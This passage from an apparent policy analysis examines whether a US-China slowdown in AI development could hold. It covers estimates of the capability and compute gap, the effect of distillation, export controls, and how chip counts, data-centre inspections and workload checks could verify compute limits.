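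The agreement also depends on the leader's threat to restart. The game assumes that a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, but the scenario it is based on puts the risk at 80 per cent. At that level, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably destroy both countries. The follower can work this out, so inspections do not deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If the scenario's risk is instead 28 per cent, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

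Some of what Gan leaves out could make an agreement last longer. The two governments might renew it repeatedly, and a government that expected to keep dealing with its rival would lose more by cheating. They could also slow the growth of compute, which Gan holds fixed. Other omissions could shorten the agreement. Inspectors in the model never raise false alarms, and Gan doesn't count the military secrets a country might reveal by letting them in. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whom Gan cites, think the risk of revealing such secrets is a main reason arms control is so rare.

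Gan set out to test the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which calls for a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the main example supports. Cheaper monitoring, matched safety research, and rules that tighten as compute grows might close part of that gap.

Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout. Suppose the countries have signed the agreement and paid for just enough monitoring to deter cheating at the start. If one country still expects the other to advance secretly, advancing is worth 1.0 to it, while pausing is worth about 0.73 before the cost of monitoring, because inspectors will probably detect the other country's advance too late. Two governments that distrusted each other could therefore both break an agreement that each would have preferred to keep.

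## Estimates of the gap and of what a slowdown would do to it

The follower in Gan's model starts six months behind. That is a reasonable figure for China in 2026, but published estimates range from three to ten months, depending on which models and tests the researchers chose. It is harder to estimate how much of the gap would remain during an American slowdown, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models.

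### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Part of that spread comes from release schedules. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers launch models only every few weeks or months. The measured gap therefore jumps when an American company releases a model and drops when a Chinese one does, even if research in both countries is moving steadily.

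The scores are uncertain too. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in the same month, 144.6. The index rose 17 points in the year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and at that rate the 7.4-point difference equals about five months of progress. Within Epoch's uncertainty ranges, the difference could be as small as 1.6 points (about one month) or as large as 16.2 points (about eleven months).

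The choice of tests matters at least as much. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. An American government study in May found a gap similar to the larger one. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to. If so, the secret tests are the better guide to how a model would handle a task it wasn't prepared for.

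Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and people sometimes quote the lag of open models as if it were China's. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In September, Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models in general. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. None of these figures covers Chinese companies' closed models.

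Figures based on released models probably understate the American lead. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Its analyst adds two months to account for this, a personal estimate that would raise the lead from the measured seven months to about nine.

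By November the gap seemed to be widening. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, a lead of 38 per cent. In June the best American model had led by about 17 per cent. But the firm had recently changed its tests, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is real.

### What 2.7 per cent means

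Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, which sounds like a tie. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying scores, which come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

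The American model leads by 39 points. Under the chess-style formula normally used for these ratings, that means people prefer it about 56 per cent of the time, which is a real but narrow lead in everyday usefulness. This is more useful than expressing the gap as 2.7 per cent of 1,464, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing the models. Many users probably never ask a question hard enough to separate the two models, so their preferences are weak evidence about finding software flaws or running a long research project.

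The Global Times article that Sputnik republished attributed American talk of a slowdown to anxiety, and cited the 2.7 per cent gap as one reason for that anxiety. Americans who oppose slowing down also cite a small gap. David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, argued that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". Supporters of tighter export controls tend to cite compute instead, because the American lead there is very large and much of China's supply depends on American chips.

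A more accurate estimate of the gap might do little to settle the argument over a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could risk slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was always "the larger, the better".

### Counting compute

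Nobody publishes a full count of China's AI chips, so researchers estimate the total in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign capacity and got about 2.7 million. A colleague estimated how many chips China's AI work would need and got 2.8 million, but admitted to a lot of guesswork. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site.

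Smuggling is one reason for the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China had.

Comparisons with the United States differ even more, mostly because they count different things. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China, a ratio of about three to one that does not account for American chips being faster. Epoch's data measure computing power, which does reflect speed. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, these data show the United States getting about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026 and China less than 10 per cent, a ratio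 of more than seven to one.

IFP's ratio of 16 to one compares the top laboratories in each country and includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A study that Anthropic cited in May estimated that tighter American restrictions would leave the United States with 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Tighter restrictions should produce a higher ratio than IFP's, so the two studies must be measuring different things.

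CSIS argued that the right test was whether China had enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American model, not how national totals compared. It thought China already had enough for a training run of about 100,000 chips, the American scale at the time. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* made a similar point in 2025. In its scenario, the United States has five times as much compute but leads by only three to six months, because American companies divide their chips among themselves while Beijing pools a large part of its own. IFP's focus on top laboratories partly addresses this objection, but its ratio would change quickly if China decided to pool its chips.

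### From 16 times the compute to a lead of 13 months

IFP's estimate links the gap in compute to the gap in models. As ChinaTalk describes the method, IFP looked at how capability had risen with compute in the past and concluded that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China:

13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

This is close to Epoch's average of seven, which is some evidence for the estimate. But if IFP overestimated the effects of both compute and distillation, the errors could cancel out and the answer would still look right.

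The 13-month figure also implies a price for giving up compute. What follows is a derivation from IFP's numbers, not an IFP finding. Sixteen is four doublings, so if four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25. For an American advantage of R to one,

lead without distillation = 13 × ln R / ln 16 months

Halving American compute would therefore shorten the lead by about 3.25 months. The same relation implies that effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) grows about 13-fold a year at the frontier, since 16^(12/13) is about 13.

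The derivation fits IFP's method in that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so every halving should cause about the same delay. However, IFP was explaining a gap between countries that already had very different amounts of compute, and a sudden cut might have a different effect. A developer that lost half its chips would keep its existing models and methods, so it might lose less than 3.25 months at first, but its research would then slow down and the loss would grow. In Gan's model, halving compute reduces research to 71 per cent of its previous pace, which would put the leader about 3.5 months further behind schedule for every year the cut lasted.

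Others would value compute more highly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, halving American compute would set the United States back by 3.6 to 7.2 months. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but it shows how much such estimates depend on the assumed rate of progress.

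The size of the compute ratio matters less than one might expect. The table applies IFP's rate to several of the estimates, although they do not all count the same things:

| Estimate | American advantage | Implied lead without distillation |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 scenario | 5 | 7.5 months |
| Epoch AI, chips supplied since 2022 | 7 | 9.1 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 | 10.8 months |
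| Anthropic, with tighter restrictions | 11 | 11.2 months |
| IFP, top laboratories | 16 | 13 months |

The largest ratio is more than three times the smallest, but the longest lead is less than twice the shortest.

### How much distillation is worth

Distillation has become more valuable because American companies now rely more on reinforcement learning to train their models. They spend more than half their computing resources on related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese developer that trains on an American model's answers gets some of the benefit without repeating all the trial and error.

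Anthropic said in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. In February it had reported about 16 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Both counts come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to act against distillation. They measure how much data the companies took, not how much the data improved their models.

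IFP relied partly on experiments by DeepSeek to convert data into months of progress. ChinaTalk calls these experiments useful but scarce evidence. Hindustan Times describes one distillation experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The result shows that a weak model can learn a great deal from a much stronger one, at least in mathematics. A Chinese model only a few months behind Claude has less to learn from Claude, and the experiment does not show how much such a model would gain.

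Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gave Hindustan Times a similar estimate, that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also worked with IFP, co-writing *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with Fist and others, so his estimate does not independently confirm IFP's. IFP wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, and its estimate supports that policy.

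ChinaTalk's analyst thinks China's total benefit from diffusion is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one form of it. American companies pay high prices for new training data and for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. Chinese companies can often buy the same products months later for much less. They also learn from published research, ideas circulating among researchers, and theft. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", comparing it to a cyclist saving energy by riding behind another.

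### Limiting what American developers can use

ChinaTalk then considers what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down alone. In its first scenario, American developers accept limits on their compute or on using AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, mainly because, as in the derivation above, a developer can give up a large share of its compute and lose relatively little time.

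How much lead would remain depends partly on how one reads IFP's figure for distillation. It could mean that Chinese developers recover half of any gap, or that they gain a fixed 6.5 months. The two readings agree today but not after an American cut:

| Cut in American compute | American advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if it recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
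| None | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three quarters | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The first reading seems more realistic for a large cut because diffusion weakens as the gap closes, as in Gan's model. This reading supports ChinaTalk's conclusion, but under it a cut of three quarters would leave the United States only about three months ahead of China, a lead Sacks would be unlikely to consider safe. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models would make either result look better for the United States.

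The table also assumes that Chinese compute stays constant. If it grew from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents while American compute stayed the same, the lead without distillation would shrink by about three months. A freeze on American compute that lasted two or three years could therefore shorten the lead more than a single cut by half.

This arithmetic does not cover a limit on automated research, which restricts how developers use their compute rather than how much they have. How much American developers would give up under such a limit depends on how much AI was already speeding up their research and how soon Chinese developers could do the same. The leader would give up more if automation turned out to be more useful.

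### Holding finished models back

In the second scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities grow just as fast. It expects the true gap to stay the same or widen, since Chinese developers would wait longer for each new model they could learn from.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind released American models and nine months behind the best unreleased ones. Suppose American companies held each model for six months longer before releasing it. If Chinese developers depended entirely on released American models, they would stay seven months behind those and fall to 15 months behind the unreleased ones. If they learned nothing from American models, they would stay nine months behind the best unreleased models and be only one month behind the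 released ones.

The United States keeps its lead in both cases. In the second, however, China would appear almost level in public rankings, and a government that judged the race by those rankings might drop the policy even though it was not reducing the actual lead. The delay would also give an American company more time to break a pacing agreement undetected, the problem Fudenberg and Koh found with unreleased models.

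ChinaTalk suggests combining a release delay with limits on inputs, so that the delay makes up for some of the lead lost to the limits. mtslive's *America First* goes further, suggesting that pacing American models might be enough to slow progress everywhere without a treaty. But it calls this speculation and asks for a measure of how much each foreign model derives from American ones. ChinaTalk's numbers are a first attempt at this measure. They come from one compute ratio, a historical trend and a few experiments, so they make unilateral pacing plausible but don't show that it would be safe.

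### If Chinese developers learn less from American models

Both of ChinaTalk's scenarios depend on China continuing to benefit from American models, and new safeguards may already have reduced that benefit. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports tests in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering. The attackers succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

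These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude in China, and research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect the code it writes. Customers need to see the code, and a Chinese developer can run it to find out which examples are worth training on. ChinaTalk thinks China has gained more from American models in coding than in any other area. Coding may also be the most dangerous area, because models that code well can help build their successors or attack computer systems.

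If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow over time towards 13 months, so the United States could give up more compute before losing its lead. But Chinese progress would no longer slow down when American progress did, and delaying releases would deprive Chinese developers of much less. The case for American pacing would then depend more on the size of the lead and less on China's reliance on American models.

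Chinese developers already have research of their own to build on. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, they lead the world in some research on making models more efficient. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he doubted that ByteDance could ever overtake Claude by copying it. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to a new architecture and denies that it came from distillation. ChinaTalk doubts that such research can make up for a shortage of compute, because American laboratories can run more experiments and adopt whatever Chinese developers discover.

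Some diffusion would continue even if distillation stopped. Epoch AI gives the example of a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. A developer that knows something is possible can work on repeating it without seeing any of the original model's outputs.

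Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas compute. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution predicts that the safeguards will have an effect sooner, because they interfere with the later training that companies use to update existing models. He expects the limits on remote computing to do more damage to the long pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

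These are sources' expectations and experts' judgements, and the only effect observed so far is the delay of one model. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size. The two restrictions took hold within a few months of each other, so their effects will be hard to separate.

### Whether China can supply its own chips

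China's compute may not double in 2027 as IFP projected. About 2.8 million of the projected 8.8 million H100-equivalents would be foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and the November US rule restricts such use. Without any of those chips, China would have about 6 million. At the rate derived from IFP's figures, if American industry stood still, China's growth from 4.6 to 6 million would shorten the American lead by a little over one month, while growth to 8.8 million would shorten it by three months.

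China's domestic production is much smaller. IFP estimates that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. The underlying chip counts put the American advantage at between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1, which by the same derivation would be worth a lead of 18 to 22 months. This lead is close to the 18 to 24 months McGuire hopes to get from tighter controls. It is an upper estimate, because China would still have the chips it already owns, and large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are thought to have big stockpiles.

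In a more optimistic estimate of Chinese chip production, SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But the processors would not help much without high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, a Chinese company, has begun making a type that South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

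China has a large advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Qian thinks that, for now, cheap power mainly helps China run less efficient chips. It would help more after a slowdown long enough for China to relieve its chip shortage.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year". He expects to know by the end of that year whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

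## Checking limits on computing hardware

A limit preserves the parties' relative standing only if neither can evade it undetected. In the earlier example, compute is frozen at 100 units for the leader and 40 for the follower. If the follower has another 30 units hidden, the leader's real advantage is about 1.4 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1. If the leader is hiding 30 units, its advantage is 3.25 to 1. Suspicion also undermines a limit, because a government that believes the other side is hiding chips has a reason to hide some of its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) predicts that Washington and Beijing will each believe this about the other.

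Most proposals start with hardware because developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train a leading model. Inspectors would have to find out how many such chips exist, where they are and what they are used for.

### How many chips exist

Limits on new chips are easier to check because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. If it failed, governments could halt production. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complicated to build.

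Most of these companies are in countries friendly to the United States, so it could probably see their records more easily than China could. But TSMC's records would not cover the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, so China would have to open its own factories to inspection for the count to be complete.

Chips already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smuggling into China alone could produce an error of that size if the upper end of Epoch's estimate is right.

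Scher and colleagues argue against ignoring old chips, even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring rather than their share of the world's total. A hidden cluster could train the same model no matter how many chips other people had bought since.

### Where the chips are

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and they use most of their power for work other than AI. Each government would register its chips. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, check a random sample of chips against their identifying numbers, and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed.

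These methods need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart thought that a register could be ready within a year and joint monitoring of data centre gates within two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous coverage. A less intrusive method would have chips report their own location, which inspectors could check by timing the chips' replies to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take two to four years, and doubted that existing chips could resist tampering by a capable state.

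Visits to declared sites do not reveal undeclared ones. Satellites can help find large undeclared sites, because their cooling equipment looks unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test they cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

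Electricity records have the same problem, and inspectors need the other country's utilities to hand them over. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Whistleblowers might reveal some of the smaller sites, though these have fewer employees who could talk.

All this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

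### How large a hidden stock matters

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An H100-class chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a run of that size needs

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips could do it in 29 days. If the party breaking the rule could wait a year, 79 chips would be enough. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collected set the ban at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, and the number of chips rises in proportion:

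| Largest permitted run | Chips needed to reach it in 29 days | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 79 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 79,000 |

To enforce the lowest limit during a year-long pause, inspectors would have to rule out a hidden stock of about 80 chips. Satellites can miss sites more than a hundred times that size. A million missing chips could supply a thousand secret clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to complete a forbidden run every month. Poorly connected chips might do only half as much useful work, in which case each run would need twice as many.

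Scher and colleagues want to ban any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. This rule fits the limit of 10^24 FLOP, since 16 chips would take almost five years to reach it. But 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025, and inspectors would probably learn of a slightly larger cluster only if someone reported it.

A follower that secretly trained one model with 1,000 chips would break the agreement but would probably still be well behind. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. The 100,000-chip runs that CSIS described as the American scale would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

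The Joint Chiefs' standard in 1963 was that successful cheating must not seriously affect the military balance. Under that standard, inspectors would mainly need to rule out hidden stocks of tens of thousands of chips. They could probably find most sites of that size if nobody concealed them, and would have a fair chance of finding the largest even if somebody did. A leader could reasonably accept those odds for a short pause. The odds would get worse over several years, because more efficient algorithms would let a smaller cluster do the same damage. States may also learn to train one model across several small sites, so inspectors would have to consider the total hidden stock as well as the largest site.

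### What the chips are doing

After inspectors find the chips, they still need to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions with an existing model. Both consist of the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart estimated the development times below.

| Check | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun parts of the declared work | 1–5 years | Requires access to code and a data centre that both sides trust |
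| Restrict communication between small groups of chips | Under 1 year | Also restricts some permitted uses |
| Compare power use with a sample of approved work | Under 2 years | Inspectors must see the code when they take the sample |
| Fit a tamper-proof monitoring device beside each chip | 2–5 years | Both sides must trust the device |
| Cut the power | Under 1 year | Stops permitted work too |

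These checks only require a chip's owner to show that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden run. A low limit makes even this difficult. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that its owner honestly declares as 10^25 FLOP might use 1.5 × 10^25. The difference of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is five times the limit in the draft agreement.

The communication limits have a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. This would make a very large training run impractical while still letting the chips serve a text model. But by the calculation above, a single group could reach 10^24 FLOP in 226 days without communicating with the others. The method therefore suits a high limit on training compute much better than a low one, unless the groups are smaller or inspectors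 also check what each group is running.

Newer technical work aims to reduce how much each side must trust the other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declarations. The method is not designed to find undeclared chips.

Cutting the power is the most reliable check and needs no access to code. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it as a last resort. It would also be the most expensive check for the United States, which has more chips and more customers using them. If the parties agreed to switch off whatever they could not verify, poor verification would change their relative standing.

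### When inspectors learn too much

A government may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state may arm and another monitors it. Letting in inspectors makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also show the monitoring state where its rival is weak. If τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm in a given period, an agreement based on inspections is possible only when

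lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

An agreement needs enough monitoring to keep the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learned, either by attacking or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes the minimum needed to prevent cheating is more than the inspected state can safely allow, and then no agreement can work.

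Inspections have to be more intrusive when a state can arm quickly, when it would gain a lot by doing so, and when the forbidden activity looks like a civilian one. All three conditions probably apply to AI training. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitoring state would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

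Their historical cases include Iraq, which they argue obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. They also explain why the naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships while wider arms talks failed. Spies could see battleships under construction, so no country had to admit inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they might reveal its weaknesses.

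*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to AI. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so an inspector checking a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings matter to national security. Better analysis increases this risk because it lets inspectors infer more from the same records. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same point about arms control in general.

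I think the theory applies much more strongly to workload checks than to counting chips. A count reveals a number that the country has already declared and the location of some large buildings, many of which satellites can see anyway. Workload checks use logs, code and network traffic, which reveal how a developer builds its models and what its government uses them for. Countries that would refuse a cap on training runs may therefore accept a cap on the number of chips.

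Military use makes it harder even to count chips. If the armed forces moved their work to separate sites, inspectors could examine the commercial ones without seeing military secrets, but each government would then want to exempt its military sites. An exempt site with 1,000 chips could complete a run at the 10^24 limit every month. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because they would be much harder to verify there.

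### Would cruder methods do?

Sceptics of a slowdown say that countries would accept only checks that protected their secrets, and that the tools for such checks cannot yet withstand a determined state. On this view, an agreement would have to wait for years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* offers some support, citing an assessment that the most demanding level of auditing, which includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

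Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, replied in August that governments could do without such tools. They propose that the United States and China each place inspectors in the other's leading laboratories. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment and read code, internal messages and records of what the chips were running, but could not change anything. To look for hidden projects, governments would compare chip makers' sales records with declared chip stocks, and also check satellite images and electricity data.

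A known laboratory would find it hard to conceal a large training run from people who could read its records and talk to its engineers, because such runs leave a lot of evidence. Scher and Thiergart also think that greater access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready. Hidden projects would be harder to detect. Choussat and Khoja are confident that sales records would show how many chips exist, but these records would not show where smuggled or resold chips ended up, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain to be found.

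The proposal also provides transparency by giving up most of the protection for secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, published research and espionage. Some do, but Anthropic and OpenAI have worked hard to stop distillation, which suggests that they think they still have much to protect. The comparison with Russian and American inspectors counting each other's warheads is not very reassuring either, because someone who reads a laboratory's code and experiment records could learn a great deal about how to build its models, while an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one.

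If inspectors passed methods home, the follower would gain more than the leader, because the leader has more methods worth copying. China could then catch up faster after a breakout, and the inspections would shorten the response window they were meant to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest having inspectors live on site with limited communication with their home country. This might reduce the leakage, but it would also make violations harder to report unless the inspectors had a separate channel for that.

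Better tools would therefore still be worth having, especially if they also made monitoring cheaper, because cheaper monitoring prolongs cooperation in Gan's model. The sceptics are right that protecting those secrets needs more research, but this does not show that two frightened governments would refuse to expose them.

Deciding how much doubt to accept is also a political choice. Daley writes that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often an explosion might be mistaken for an earthquake, but their estimates didn't imply either number. In an AI negotiation, opponents of an agreement could point to every cluster that inspectors might miss, and supporters could reply that most of those clusters were too small to matter.

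### American and Chinese exposure

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states. In one, a free press reports on public affairs and civilian firms own the sites to be inspected. In the other, the government conceals much more and the military runs the sites. Inspectors would reveal little new about the first state but a great deal about the second, perhaps including corruption or dissent, so the second has more reason to refuse them.

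The United States looks more like the first state and China somewhat more like the second, although private companies run much of China's AI industry too. Outsiders can already learn a lot about the largest American data centres from building permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch could name the owners of most of the world's chips but could trace many of the rest only to China as a whole. American inspectors would therefore probably learn more about China's computing power than Chinese inspectors would about America's.

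Inspections of laboratories, by contrast, would probably teach China more than the United States. The United States has the better models, including some that its companies have not released, and Chinese inspectors with access to those models' code could learn methods that Chinese developers lack. American inspectors would learn something from Chinese work on efficiency. Beijing might therefore want inspections to focus on laboratories, while Washington might want them to focus on chips and data centres. Each might describe its preference as the more rigorous.

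Declaring existing stocks would also be a problem for China. An honest declaration would include smuggled chips, and American investigators might use the identifying numbers to trace the suppliers. If China left those chips out, it would start the agreement with a hidden stock of possibly hundreds of thousands. The United States could promise not to punish anyone over chips declared on the first day, but under a freeze the smuggled chips would then count towards China's permitted level.

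## Checking limits on software and research

Even a perfect count of chips would not stop AI systems from improving. Developers can get more capability from the same hardware by using better algorithms or data, training a finished model further, or letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Software is also much easier to copy and hide than hardware. An idea for a better training method may fit on a page. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the size of the top open models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, at about one terabyte.

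### How fast a cap loses its force

A fixed cap on training compute permits more capable models every year, because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. If it rises r-fold a year, then after t years a run of C FLOP achieves what would once have taken

C × r^t FLOP

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a run at that limit will achieve after two years what once took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. To hold capability still, the cap would have to fall by the same factor:

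| Yearly rise in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Cap that holds capability still | Time for 16 chips to reach the lower cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 183 days |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 10^22 | 7 days |

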